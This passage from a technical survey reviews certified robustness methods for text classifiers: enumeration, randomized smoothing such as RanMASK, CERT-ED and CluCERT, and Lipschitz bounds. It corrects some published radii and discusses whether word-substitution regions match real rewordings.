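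The baselines may also have attacked longer texts. On IMDB, TextBugger changed an average of 18.23 words, with a standard deviation of 23.64. If every text had at most 50 words, the standard deviation could be at most 23.4 with that average, and only if every flip changed either one word or all 50. The attack therefore almost certainly ran on some longer reviews. If TextVerifier worked only on the short ones, its lower average on IMDB is partly due to its shorter texts.

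A fair test would run every attack on the same texts with the same lists. It would use enumeration as the reference because, on texts where the prover has found d*, we can calculate exactly how far each attack's bound exceeds d*.

### Where enumeration stops

Enumeration treats the classifier as a black box and needs only its predicted labels, so it works equally well for a CNN, an LSTM, a transformer or a model available only through an online service. Because it uses no relaxation, a larger or deeper model makes each run slower but does not loosen the bounds.

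The number of word changes is the main limit on enumeration. With five substitutes per word and 1,000 texts classified a second, enumeration is feasible for up to four changes in a sentence and three in a text of 100 words. That is often enough for short texts. Yang and colleagues consider r ≤ 4 sufficient for MR and SNLI because the predictions for most of those sentences flip within four changes. Three changes are too few for long reviews, since more than 60% of the IMDB reviews they tested with BERT were still safe at three changes.

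The result also depends heavily on the list of substitutes. When Xu and colleagues (2024) allowed any word in the vocabulary, 95% of the words could each flip at least 12.4% of the MR sentences when placed in the right position. The most effective 0.1% of words could each flip as many as 49.4%. These counts include flips whether or not the new sentence makes sense. But even when the new sentence had to pass an automatic similarity check, an attack that replaced a single word flipped 93.5% of the correctly classified MR sentences, so R = 0 for those sentences. With five synonyms per word, Yang and colleagues found that R = 0 for only 20% of MR sentences. The two BERT models were trained separately, but a difference this large must come mainly from the substitutes.

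A relaxation can shorten the enumeration for networks small enough to have useful linear bounds. For two changes to the six-word text, the linear bound from earlier was 2.5 − a − b − c − 2d − 2e. It is positive for eight of the fifteen pairs, such as A with B or D with F, which proves those pairs safe without running the classifier. That leaves seven pairs to test: D with E, and each of A, B and C with either D or E. Running the classifier once on each shows that only D with E flips the label. The bound could not certify the other six because of the slack in the chord.

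## Certificates from random sampling and from Lipschitz constants

Enumeration quickly becomes too slow as the number of words allowed to change grows. Random sampling needs only a few thousand runs of the classifier for a text of any length, but the resulting claims either are weaker than a proof about the model or apply to a different classifier.

| Claim | Classifier | Changed texts covered | Chance of error |
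|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | the model itself | every text within the radius | none |
| Smoothing certificate | a vote over altered copies | every text within the radius | chosen in advance, usually 5% per text |
| Share estimate | the model itself | a percentage, with no guarantee for any single text | chosen in advance |

On the six-word text, the base model has a radius of 1, and 42 of the 64 variants (65.6%) keep the original label. A smoothed classifier can be built by picking each word or its substitute with equal probability and taking a vote over many such copies. Whichever variant it receives, it draws copies from the same 64 texts, so the original label always gets 65.6% of the vote. No replacement can flip the smoothed classifier, so its radius is 6, although replacing D and E still flips the base model.

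SAFER, by Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), works in much this way and scales to BERT. Real synonym lists overlap only partly, so the vote can shift when a word changes. The certificate therefore depends on the size of the overlap. It covers only substitutes on the defender's list, but attackers may use other lists or misspell words.

### The masking certificate

RanMASK, introduced by Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, hides random words instead of replacing them with synonyms. Each copy of an n-word text keeps k random words and has a blank marker in place of the others. The base model is trained on such copies. It labels each one, and RanMASK outputs the majority label.

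To derive the certificate, compare a text with a version that differs in r words, and apply the same mask to both. If the mask hides all r changed words, the two copies are identical and get the same label. This happens with probability C(n − r, k)/C(n, k). The votes can differ only on the remaining masks, so the majority label loses at most

Δ = 1 − C(n − r, k)/C(n, k).

If p is the label's share of the vote on the original text, the label keeps its majority as long as p − Δ > 0.5. For 20 words of which 2 are kept, and a proved vote of at least 0.95, this gives:

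| Words changed | Chance that the mask hides them all | Vote still guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.850 |
| 2 | 0.805 | 0.755 |
| 3 | 0.716 | 0.666 |
| 4 | 0.632 | 0.582 |
| 5 | 0.553 | 0.503 |
| 6 | 0.479 | 0.429 |

The certificate covers changes to at most five words. The replacements can be anything, including antonyms and typos, because the proof uses only the copies of the text in which they are hidden. The method also works with a base model of any size, whereas interval bounds become useless on deep models.

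Even a unanimous vote could not certify six changes here, since the guaranteed vote would be 0.479. Hiding more words raises the maximum number of changes that a vote can certify. If one word were kept instead of two, a unanimous vote would certify nine changes, but the base model would have to classify the text from a single word.

### Where the confidence level enters

A 20-word text with two words kept has only 190 masks, so a program can try them all and compute the vote exactly. A 43-word news item with four words kept has 123,410 masks, and longer texts have far more. RanMASK therefore samples masks and computes a lower confidence limit on the vote with the Clopper–Pearson method, which finds the smallest true share compatible with the count. For the lower limit to reach 0.95 at 95% confidence, about 962 of 1,000 samples must vote for the label.

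The 5% risk is that an unlucky sample makes this limit too high. If the limit is correct, the certificate covers every change within the radius, including any an attacker chooses. The risk applies to each text separately, so among 1,000 texts about 50 limits could be too high, though many of the certificates based on them would still be true.

The certificate also applies to the vote over all masks, but a deployed classifier samples only some of them. In the example, the guaranteed vote with five changed words is only 0.503. If the true vote were that low, a classifier that sampled 100 new copies would often give the wrong label.

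### Why RanMASK's published radii are too large

Zeng and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a version of BERT with improved training, on 1,000 texts per dataset. They used 1,000 copies of each text to choose the label and 5,000 more to compute the limit. The best median radius was 5 on AG News, with 90% of words masked, and 2 on SST, with 70% masked. Accuracy was 91.1% on AG News and 83.3% on SST, about 3 and 11 points below ordinary RoBERTa.

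Both radii appear to be one too large. The published procedure raises the number of changes until the test fails, then returns that number instead of the last one that passed. This would explain why the reported median is 1 on SST with 20% of words masked. At that setting, a changed word stays visible in about 80% of the copies, so the test cannot certify even one change. The corrected medians for the best settings would be 4 and 1.

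The radii also rely on an approximation. Some copies that show a changed word did not vote for the label originally, so the change cannot reduce the label's vote share through them. If β is the share of copies showing a changed word that did vote for the label, the loss is at most βΔ rather than Δ. β depends on which words change, so a proof has to use its largest possible value. Zeng and colleagues instead used p, after finding that β is close to p when the changed positions are random.

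An attacker can target the most influential words rather than choose positions at random. In the 20-word example, suppose the classifier labels 152 of the 190 masked copies "positive", including all 70 that show at least one of four strongly positive words. The positive share is 0.8, and with β = 0.8 the test certifies four changes, because 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.368 = 0.505, which is above 0.5. If the attacker flips all 70 copies by replacing those four words with strongly negative ones, only 82 positive votes remain, or 43%, and the label changes despite the certificate. Setting β = 1 avoids this error and certifies three changes.

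### Insertions and deletions

Masking cannot handle inserted words, because it preserves the length of the text, so two texts of different lengths never produce the same masked copy. CISS (Zhao and colleagues, 2022) applies the random noise to an internal representation of the text instead of to the words, but it also covers only substitutions. Text-CRS (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds separate certificates for reordering, insertion and deletion.

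Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, argue that Text-CRS covers only some of the possible edits at any given distance, and that its certified radius in edit distance is zero for every text longer than two words. Their method makes random copies of a text by deleting each word with probability p_del and closing the gaps. If an edit inserts "really" into a sentence, any copy that drops the inserted word could also have come from the original sentence.

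When an attacker replaces r words, a copy loses all of them with probability p_del^r. The leading label can therefore lose at most 1 − p_del^r of the vote, and the runner-up can gain at most the same amount. If g is the proved gap between their votes, the certified radius is

r = ⌊ log(1 − g/2) / log p_del ⌋.

The paper proves that the same radius holds for any mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements. The radius is 5 when p_del = 0.9 and the gap is 0.9.

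The experiments used RoBERTa, with 1,000 copies for the prediction, 4,000 copies for the radius, and a confidence level of 95%. LUN and SatNews contain reliable and unreliable news, and Spam-assassin contains emails. The last column gives the formula's result for a unanimous vote.

| Data | Average words | Words deleted | Ordinary accuracy | CERT-ED accuracy | Median radius | Largest possible radius |
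|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 80% | 94.84 | 93.33 | 2 | 3 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 93.47 | 88.26 | 2 | 6 |
| Spam-assassin | 228 | 90% | 98.02 | 97.81 | 6 | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 90% | 99.16 | 98.28 | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 95% | 94.22 | 92.07 | 8 | 13 |

The accuracy loss ranges from 0.2 points for spam to 5.2 for film reviews, where a single word such as "not" can decide the label. On Spam-assassin and LUN, the median radius equals the largest one the method can certify, so it reflects the deletion rate rather than the limit of the classifier's robustness. *AdaptDel* (2025) replaces the fixed deletion rate with an adaptable one.

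RanMASK reached the same median radius as CERT-ED on every dataset except SatNews, where it reached 7. On AG News with 80% masking, Huang, Marchant and colleagues measured a median of 2 for RanMASK, while the original paper gives 3. This is further evidence that the original figures are one too large. At the same radius, CERT-ED's guarantee covers more texts than RanMASK's, because edit distance allows insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. On SatNews, CERT-ED certified up to 10¹⁰ times as many changed texts as RanMASK at the same accuracy.

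### Certificates for large language models

Sampling can also produce certificates for models that are available only through an online service. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, applied it to ChatGPT-3.5, an older OpenAI chat model, as follows:

1. A language model ranks the words of the text and keeps only the most important ones.
2. The program makes 1,000 copies of the shortened text, replacing random words with synonyms from WordNet and similar sources.
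3. It groups the copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group.
4. ChatGPT-3.5 labels these copies, and the vote determines the radius.

On 2,000 examples per dataset, the average radius was 1.58 words for SST, 3.51 for AG News and 1.16 for GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. RanMASK averaged 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 on the same shortened texts. Grouping by meaning accounts for only 0.07 to 0.13 of the increase. Using a synonym list also made the method about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise, an earlier method in which a language model fills in the masked words.

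The smoothed version of Vicuna, an open language model, classified 91.0% of SST and 84.3% of AG News correctly. The paper gives no figures for Vicuna without smoothing, so it is unclear how much smoothing reduced accuracy.

These radii are better treated as estimates than as certificates. They are calculated with the same shortcut for β as RanMASK, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge assumes independence. Their proof also requires the original and changed texts to produce identical copies whenever the changed words are hidden. But a synonym depends on the word it replaces, so a changed word can still affect the copy. The method also discards the smaller groups, and the bound on the shift in votes does not account for the possibility that a changed text has a different largest group.

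Even if these gaps were closed, the radius would count changes to the shortened text, and changing one word of the original could lead the language model to keep a different set of words.

### Attacking the smoothed classifier

An upper bound for a smoothed classifier has to come from a text that changes the label chosen by its vote. A text that flips the base model's label is a candidate, but D and E show that this flip alone is not enough.

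Voting can cause an attack to miss weaknesses. If nearly all copies vote the same way, replacing one word hardly changes the count, so a greedy search such as TextFooler can't tell which replacements help. Averaging the base model's raw scores over the copies reveals smaller changes. Zeng and colleagues ran TextFooler against the voting and averaging versions on AG News, with BERT as the base model. The table gives accuracy under attack in percent.

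| Smoothing method | Majority vote | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| SAFER | 78.6 | 26.1 |
| RanMASK, 5% masked | 68.6 | 13.2 |
| RanMASK, 90% masked | 51.9 | 47.3 |

With 5% masking, the certificate formula gives no guarantee, because a changed word stays visible in about 95% of the copies. The 68.6% is therefore probably due mostly to a weak attack. Zeng and colleagues recommend using averaged scores to evaluate a defence, but the certificate covers only the classifier that votes, so any flip found with averaged scores still needs to be checked against the vote.

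Other results suggest that ordinary attacks overestimate the robustness of smoothed models. In *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023), random masking was more vulnerable to attacks when each prediction used more than one random copy of the text. The paper concludes that most of the apparent robustness came from disrupting the attack. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) reports that an attack called MAYA reduced RanMASK's accuracy on AG News to 19.8%.

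The papers differ in what they attack:

- RanMASK: Zeng and colleagues attack the smoothed classifier, with 100 copies per prediction instead of the 5,000 behind the certificates.
- CERT-ED: Huang, Marchant and colleagues also attack the smoothed classifier with 100 copies. In addition, they find flips on an ordinary RoBERTa and test them on the smoothed one.
- CluCERT: Wang and colleagues certify ChatGPT-3.5 but attack Vicuna, so the two sets of results do not bound the same quantity.

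TextFooler reduced CERT-ED's accuracy to 54.0% on IMDB and 56.1% on AG News, compared with 8.0% and 22.1% for ordinary RoBERTa. These figures may be too high, because an attack that ran for more than ten minutes counted as a failure. Clare, an attack that also inserts words, timed out on every SatNews run, so the 93.2% reported under that attack is the clean accuracy.

The main results in all three papers give the share of texts whose classification each attack flipped, but not how many words it changed, so they provide no upper bound on an individual text's radius to compare with the certified lower bound.

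### Estimating the share of harmful changes

Sampling can also estimate how often perturbations change the original model's label. Yang and colleagues define PR as the share of texts in a perturbation set that the model labels correctly. Counting the correctly labelled texts exactly is #P-hard in general, so they draw N texts from the set uniformly at random and estimate PR as the share of those that the model labels correctly.

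Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an estimate is likely to be from the truth. The probability of an error of at least ε is at most 2·exp(−2Nε²). To keep this below δ, it is enough to take

N > ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.025 and a failure probability of 0.005, this gives 800 × ln 400, or about 4,793 samples. Yang and colleagues used 5,000. The required number of samples does not depend on the length of the text or the size of the perturbation set.

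They estimated PR for 1,000 test texts per dataset, allowing up to 25% of the words to change. For BERT on IMDB, PR was above 0.9 for 90.66% of the texts. Under the same limit, their PDP attack changed the predicted label of 89.9% of the correctly classified reviews. If both figures came from the same reviews, the attack would succeed on at least 80.56% of them even though each keeps its correct label under more than 90% of random changes.

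The two results are compatible because an attack needs to find only one flip, and PR can be high as long as flips are rare. Suppose a 100-word text has five substitutes per word, and the label flips only when three particular words change to three particular substitutes. An attack that finds this combination proves R ≤ 2. A random text with up to 25 changes contains it about once in 9,000 draws, so PR is above 0.999. A sample of 5,000 texts would more likely than not miss it.

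For the same reason, an estimate of 1 does not prove that a text is robust. It shows with high confidence that at least 97.5% of the variants keep the label, but if there are 10³⁰ variants, as many as 2.5 × 10²⁸ could still change it.

Yang and colleagues conclude that well-trained models are usually robust to word changes when nobody is attacking them. This conclusion assumes that people choose among synonyms at random. PR can still distinguish between models that are all easy to attack. It was above 0.9 for 90.97% of MR sentences with BERT and for 79.22% with the bidirectional LSTM.

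### A radius from one run of the network

LipsLev, the method Abad Rocamora and colleagues developed for character edits, proves a radius for the model itself without sampling. It uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Let m be the margin and G its Lipschitz constant, with input changes measured in edit distance. After k edits the margin is at least m − Gk, so the label holds as long as k < m/G. With m = 3.4 and G = 1.5, the proved radius is 2. Computing m takes one run of the network, and G is computed from the weights.

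Edit distance compares sequences of characters, but the inner layers of a network contain sequences of vectors. LipsLev measures those with the ERP distance, in which inserting or deleting a vector costs its length, and replacing one vector with another costs the distance between them. Each layer then has its own constant, and their product covers the whole network:

G = ‖w_y − w_ŷ‖ · M(K₁) · … · M(K_l) · M(E).

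M(E) is the most that one edit can change the sequence of embeddings. Each M(Kᵢ) is the sum of the sizes of a convolutional layer's weights over the positions in its window, because one changed character appears in several windows. The first factor is the size of the difference between the two classes' output weights.

Ordinary training makes G far too large. On SST, G was between 129 and 2,850, depending on the norm, and verified accuracy was zero. LipsLev therefore divides each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant during training, which keeps G at or below 1. This reduced clean accuracy on the validation data from 86–89% to 63–67%, where always guessing the more common class would score about 56%. Adding a penalty on G to the loss worked no better. The resulting networks either had almost no verified accuracy or hardly beat that 56% baseline.

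The next table uses the same networks as the earlier comparison of intervals with enumeration. All figures are percentages, and the edits are single characters.

| Data | Exact, 1 edit | LipsLev, 1 edit | Under attack, 2 edits | LipsLev, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 62.07 | 38.80 | 46.47 | 13.93 |
| SST | 48.78 | 14.57 | 30.70 | 0.73 |
| Fake-News | 86.67 | 85.33 | 76.00 | 68.67 |
| IMDB | 67.43 | 31.37 | 59.77 | 5.90 |

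At one edit, LipsLev certifies a higher robust accuracy than the interval method on AG News, the same on Fake-News, and a lower one on SST and IMDB. At two edits, it is the only method in the comparison that gives a lower bound, because enumeration ran out of time and the interval method does not support two edits. The true robust accuracy on AG News at two edits is therefore between 13.93% and 46.47%.

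In the paper's timings, LipsLev was between about 900 and 165,000 times faster than the alternatives, which is three to five orders of magnitude rather than the four to seven the paper states. For the AG News network in the table, LipsLev took 0.0097 seconds per text, compared with 29 seconds for enumeration and 32 for intervals.

The theorem covers ReLU networks with any number of convolutional layers that sum their outputs over all positions. The experiments used one convolutional layer, and multiplying the worst cases of several layers would probably loosen the bound. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) still describes LipsLev as a method for convolutional classifiers.

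Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain why transformers are harder to certify. Most transformers read tokens, which are groups of characters, so the proof would also need to bound how much one edit can change the grouping. Standard attention also has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have worked around this for images by modifying the network or by bounding the constant only near a given input, but those solutions use ordinary distances between vectors and do not easily extend to edit distance.

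## Whether the certified region holds the sentences that matter

Every certificate so far covers a set of vectors or a set of changed texts. Its user usually wants to know something else, namely whether the classifier will label rewordings of a sentence correctly. That conclusion follows only under two further assumptions:

- The region contains the rewordings that people will actually write.
- Every text in the region should have the original label.

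An upper bound needs its own assumption, that the text which flips the label should still have the old one.

If the set leaves out common rewordings, a proof over it remains valid but doesn't cover them. If it includes unsuitable words, a proof still covers all the suitable ones, because a proof over a set holds for every subset, but the upper bound can become meaningless. For example, if the list for "good" includes "bad", a classifier that correctly labels "the movie was good" as positive should change its prediction when "bad" replaces "good". R is then 0, and it can be raised only by making the classifier worse.

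### Neighbouring words that are not synonyms

Words with opposite meanings appear in nearly the same contexts, so embeddings such as GloVe can place them close together. *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) warns that this can happen with "good" and "bad". *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) shows the same problem in GloVe and a way to reduce it.

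| Word | Nearest words in GloVe | Nearest words after counter-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

Counter-fitting adjusts finished word vectors using lists of known synonyms and antonyms. Let d be one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so d = 0 if they point the same way and d = 1 if they are at right angles. The method minimises the sum of three penalties:

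- for each pair of antonyms, max(0, 1 − d), which pushes them apart until they are at right angles
- for each pair of synonyms, d, which pulls them together
- for each pair of words that were neighbours in the original space, the amount by which their distance has grown, which preserves the rest of the structure

Mrkšić and colleagues tested the corrected vectors on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people ranked by similarity of meaning. The correction raised GloVe's rank correlation with the human ranking from 0.41 to 0.58. Using only WordNet antonyms raised it to 0.52, and using only synonyms raised it to 0.46. Individual annotators reach 0.78 on average, so the corrected vectors are still well short of human judgement.

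Counter-fitted neighbours are often not synonyms either. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) finds that only a tiny fraction of the words in substitution sets from counter-fitted GloVe are real synonyms. The small size of the word lists helps explain this, since Mrkšić and colleagues had 31,828 synonym pairs for 76,427 words, fewer than one synonym per word on average. An attack that takes the 50 nearest neighbours therefore gets mostly words about which the lists contain no information. Taking synonyms directly from WordNet causes a different problem, because attacks ignore which sense of the word the sentence uses.

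A substitute can also change the meaning of a text without changing its correct label. Replacing "China" with "U.S." in a news item changes the facts it reports, but usually not whether it belongs under business or sport. A topic classifier that changes its prediction after this swap has probably made a mistake, but a fact-checking classifier could be right to do so. Whether a substitute is suitable therefore depends on the task as well as on the two words.

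### Boxes shaped by rewordings

In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) call the mismatch between regions and sentences the "embedding gap", which includes cases where sentences with different meanings lie close together. They studied this gap with small sentence classifiers like those in the safeNLP benchmark.

The work uses two datasets. R-U-A-Robot has 6,800 questions, half of which ask, or may be asking, whether the user is talking to a machine. The medical dataset has 2,917 queries, 1,417 of them medical. In both, the verifier has to prove that the network recognises the class that matters for safety.

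Casadio and colleagues compared two ways of building regions. The geometric way puts a cube around each sentence, extending ε in every direction. The other generates variants of the sentence, embeds them and takes the smallest box that contains them all. Before drawing the box, they rotate the axes to match the directions in which the data vary most, which makes the box tighter. The variants include typing errors, word edits such as dropping or repeating a word, and rewordings by the language models Polyjuice and Vicuna.

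To measure how well the regions cover real rewordings, they generated a set V of altered sentences and calculated the share that falls inside at least one region:

generalisability = |V ∩ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ S_l)| / |V|.

The table compares this share with the share of regions proved safe, both in percent. ERAN is an incomplete verifier based on relaxations, and Marabou is a complete one. The last column is for networks trained on the same kind of region. A dash means the paper gives no result.

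| Data and regions | New texts inside | Proved, ERAN | Proved, Marabou | Marabou, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, cubes, ε = 0.005 | 1.95 | 88.67 | – | – |
| Robot, cubes, ε = 0.05 | 38.47 | 0.00 | 1.79 | 18.46 |
| Robot, word edits | 47.67 | 1.80 | 11.69 | 45.12 |
| Robot, one large box | 50.91 | 0.00 | – | – |
| Medical, cubes, ε = 0.005 | 0.09 | 97.86 | – | – |
| Medical, cubes, ε = 0.05 | 28.49 | 5.00 | 37.96 | 62.57 |
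| Medical, Polyjuice rewordings | 28.74 | 50.09 | 61.57 | 82.24 |
| Medical, one large box | 37.13 | 0.00 | – | – |

The smallest cubes are easy to verify but nearly useless. On the medical data, ERAN verified almost 98% of them, but together they contain only 10 of 11,209 new texts, so most of these certificates cover the original sentence and perhaps no other. A single box around the whole class contains far more texts, but ERAN cannot verify it.

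Boxes shaped by word edits contain more texts than cubes of about the same volume, and their proofs succeed more often, so shape matters as well as size. On the medical data, the advantage is almost entirely in how often the proofs succeed. The Polyjuice boxes contain only 28 more texts than the larger cubes, although the boxes' average volume is about 200 times as large.

Casadio and colleagues describe the 47.67% as the share of new texts inside verified boxes, but the calculation includes every box, whether or not Marabou proved it. This is clear from the large box, which has a generalisability of 50.91% without any proof. Marabou proved fewer than half of the word-edit boxes even after training, so the share of texts covered by a proof may be much lower.

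In a later experiment, only the proved boxes count. Each box encloses a sentence and up to 16 variants, made from typing errors, word edits and rewordings by Vicuna. After training, Marabou proved 70.61% of the medical boxes, and these contained 70.05% of the variants. For R-U-A-Robot, the figures were 15.92% and 19.00%.

The close match on the medical data suggests that these variants are the ones used to build the boxes. Every box contains its own variants by construction, so proving 70% of the boxes would cover about 70% of the variants. Another result supports this. When Casadio and colleagues discarded variants whose embeddings were too far from the original, 96.2% of the medical variants remained, and Marabou proved 73.47% of the new boxes. Multiplying the two gives 70.7%, close to the reported 70.6%. If the variants are the same, the figures don't measure coverage of new rewordings.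 A better test would build the boxes from some rewordings and measure coverage on others, preferably written by people.

### What training on the boxes changes

Casadio and colleagues also used adversarial training, searching for adversarial examples only within each box. On the medical data, this raised the share of Polyjuice boxes that Marabou could prove from 61.57% to 82.24%, while accuracy fell by one point to 93.49%. Adding the rewordings to the training data instead lowered the proved share to 38.22%.

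Casadio and colleagues conclude that knowledge of meaning is key to this improvement, but training on plain cubes with ε = 0.05 also helps a great deal. On the robot word-edit boxes, training on cubes reached 41.93%, compared with 45.12% for training on the boxes themselves. On the medical Polyjuice boxes, which training is better depends on the verifier. Marabou proved 66.22% after training on cubes and 82.24% after training on the boxes, while ERAN proved 59.76% and 57.36%.

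The choice of verifier has a similarly large effect. For the same network and Polyjuice boxes, α,β-CROWN proved 88.41% of the boxes safe, Marabou 82.24% and ERAN 57.36%. A complete verifier with enough time would have proved every safe box, so Marabou must have left at least 6% of the boxes unsettled.

Training also makes the robot classifier more likely to answer "yes". In the later experiment, the share of relevant test questions it recognised rose from 91.3% to 98.6%, but the share of its "yes" answers that were correct fell from 95.7% to 85.0%.

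### Wrong sentences inside the box

Even a box with good coverage can contain sentences that should have a different label. Casadio and colleagues define the embedding error as the share of boxes that contain at least one text from the other class. This error was zero for every medical network and at most 0.09% for R-U-A-Robot, or 3 of 3,400 boxes. One such text was "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?".

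The percentage looks too small because it is a share of all 3,400 boxes, and Marabou had proved only about 744 of them. The count must cover only proved boxes, since it differs between networks that share the same boxes. As a share of the proved boxes, the error is about 0.4%.

A more serious problem is that the measure uses only variants of sentences from the other class. If Vicuna rewords a question about the chatbot's identity into a different question, the result still counts as belonging in the box. In one example from the paper, Vicuna turned "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human.

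Two annotators checked 290 pairs of original and altered sentences. One judged that 78% of Vicuna's rewordings of R-U-A-Robot questions kept their label, and the other judged that 70% did. If each box holds five such rewordings and errors are independent, the chance that all five keep the label is 29% or 17%. Before any filtering, most R-U-A-Robot boxes would then contain at least one sentence whose label had changed. This estimate is rough because the annotators often disagreed about which sentences had changed label. Rule-based edits kept the label more often, in 85% to 98% of cases.

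How much these errors matter depends on how the classifier is used. A filter that blocks medical questions will unnecessarily refuse a harmless sentence inside a proved box. If the box is supposed to contain only harmless sentences, the filter is certain to let through any dangerous sentence inside it.

### Robustness to negation, mixed feelings and sarcasm

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska argue that even a perfect synonym list would test too little. Word substitutions can turn "the movie was good" into "the film was nice", but not into "an enjoyable thriller". Substitution tests also check only whether the label stays the same, whereas some changes should flip it. For example, adding "not" to "the movie was good" should change the label, and a classifier that keeps the same label is wrong even though it is stable.

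Their alternative, semantic robustness, starts from a linguistic rule such as negation. The rule generates new texts with known correct labels, which may differ from the original's. A classifier with accuracy p on the task is robust to the rule when its average accuracy on the generated texts is at least p − τ, where τ is a small tolerance.

They tested this with sentence templates such as "This [genre] movie is not [very] [bad]", which should count as positive. Mixed-sentiment templates combine praise and criticism but have a clear overall verdict. Sarcastic templates include a polite request to throw the film into the ocean. The table gives accuracy in percent for networks trained on SST, all of which scored about 90% on ordinary test sentences. Except for BERT, the figures are averages over 20 networks.

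| Network | Negation | Mixed sentiment | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 40 | 47 | 51 |
| CNN | 40 | 50 | 47 |
| LSTM | 48 | 51 | 56 |
| Self-attention | 48 | 55 | 52 |
| BERT | 79 | 70 | 85 |

The small networks do about as well as guessing, and some do worse on negation. One would expect this if they mainly add up positive and negative words, since the "bad" in "not bad" would then count against the film. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suspect that BERT does better mainly because of its large-scale pre-training. A very deep LSTM without such pre-training reached only 58% on negation.

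Training on extra examples of each phenomenon helped some networks. The LSTM's accuracy rose from 48% to 64% on negation but fell from 56% to 48% on sarcasm. The CNN gained at most three points on any of the three phenomena.

The experiment most relevant to certificates compares ordinary networks with networks trained on interval bounds. Its results are more mixed than La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's conclusion that interval training does comparably or worse on these phenomena. With ε = 0.001, interval training lowered the score of fully connected networks on mixed sentiment from 47% to 29%, but raised that of CNNs on negation from 38% to 50%, an improvement the paper marks as statistically significant.

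The balls in this experiment were also tiny. Even the larger ε, 0.01, was only 0.3% of the embedding space's diameter of about 3.17. The experiment shows that stability in a very small ball doesn't ensure that a network handles negation correctly. It is weaker evidence about networks trained on whole synonym lists, as in the 2019 work on intervals.

Semantic robustness is an average over generated texts, so a classifier can meet the definition and still fail on some of them. But because the templates have finite word lists, a program can run the classifier on every version of a template, such as all 1,000 versions of one with three slots and ten words for each. If the classifier labels every version correctly, the result is an exact certificate for that template, including cases where negation should change the label.

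### Do attack texts keep their meaning?

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate whether successful attacks had preserved the meaning of the text, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of a genetic attack 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). A grammar checker found more errors after the attack than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. People asked to tell altered MR sentences from real ones were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

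We learn little about the classifier from some of these flips. When TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, as a human reader's judgment might. Other flips are clearly errors, such as when BERT's prediction for "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changes after "film" becomes "films".

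Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's rules to require much greater similarity between the swapped words and between the whole sentences, and to reject any change that introduced a grammatical error. Average ratings for meaning rose to about 4, and far fewer attacks on BERT succeeded.

| Data | Success before (%) | Success after (%) | Meaning before | Meaning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
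| IMDB | 85.0 | 13.9 | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2 | 5.3 | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6 | 10.6 | 3.37 | 4.18 |

The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop. Without it, the success rate on IMDB returned to 87.1%, whereas removing the grammar check raised it only to 15.0%. A better search made little difference. Under the strict rules, the genetic search flipped 12.0% of MR sentences and the greedy search 10.6%, although the genetic search ran the classifier about 160 times as often.

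Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to current synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. Their evidence is a set of failed searches, which doesn't prove that no successful attack exists. Strict rules on substitution also make a proof faster to compute, because they leave fewer substitutes to check. With one substitute per word instead of five, checking every combination of up to four changes in a 20-word sentence takes about six seconds instead of 53 minutes, at 1,000 texts a second.

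Later studies also found that many substitutions change the meaning. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowdworkers tended to disagree that the new word preserved the meaning, whether or not they saw the rest of the sentence. This was true of every attack tested, including those that take their candidates from a language model. Such candidates can fit the context and still change the meaning, as when "bad" replaces "good" in "the movie was good".

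*Double Perturbation* (2021) asked annotators to judge only the sentiment of texts from 100 successful attacks. This test is less demanding than a test of meaning and closer to what a sentiment certificate needs, since a substitution can change a text's meaning and still be a fair test of a sentiment classifier. After a synonym swap, the sentiment stayed the same for 85% of the original texts but only 71% of the texts that the attack had constructed.

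### Where a narrow claim is enough

A certificate for an imperfect set still holds for every sentence in that set, which is enough when the requirement is that the classifier give the same answer across the set. For example, a company might require that its topic classifier give the same answer whichever country a news item names. The set should then include replacing "China" with "U.S.", even though the two words are not synonyms, and a proof over a list of country names shows that the classifier meets the requirement for those names in each text certified. Similar requirements could cover people's names in a classifier that sorts job applications, or single typing errors on neighbouring keys.

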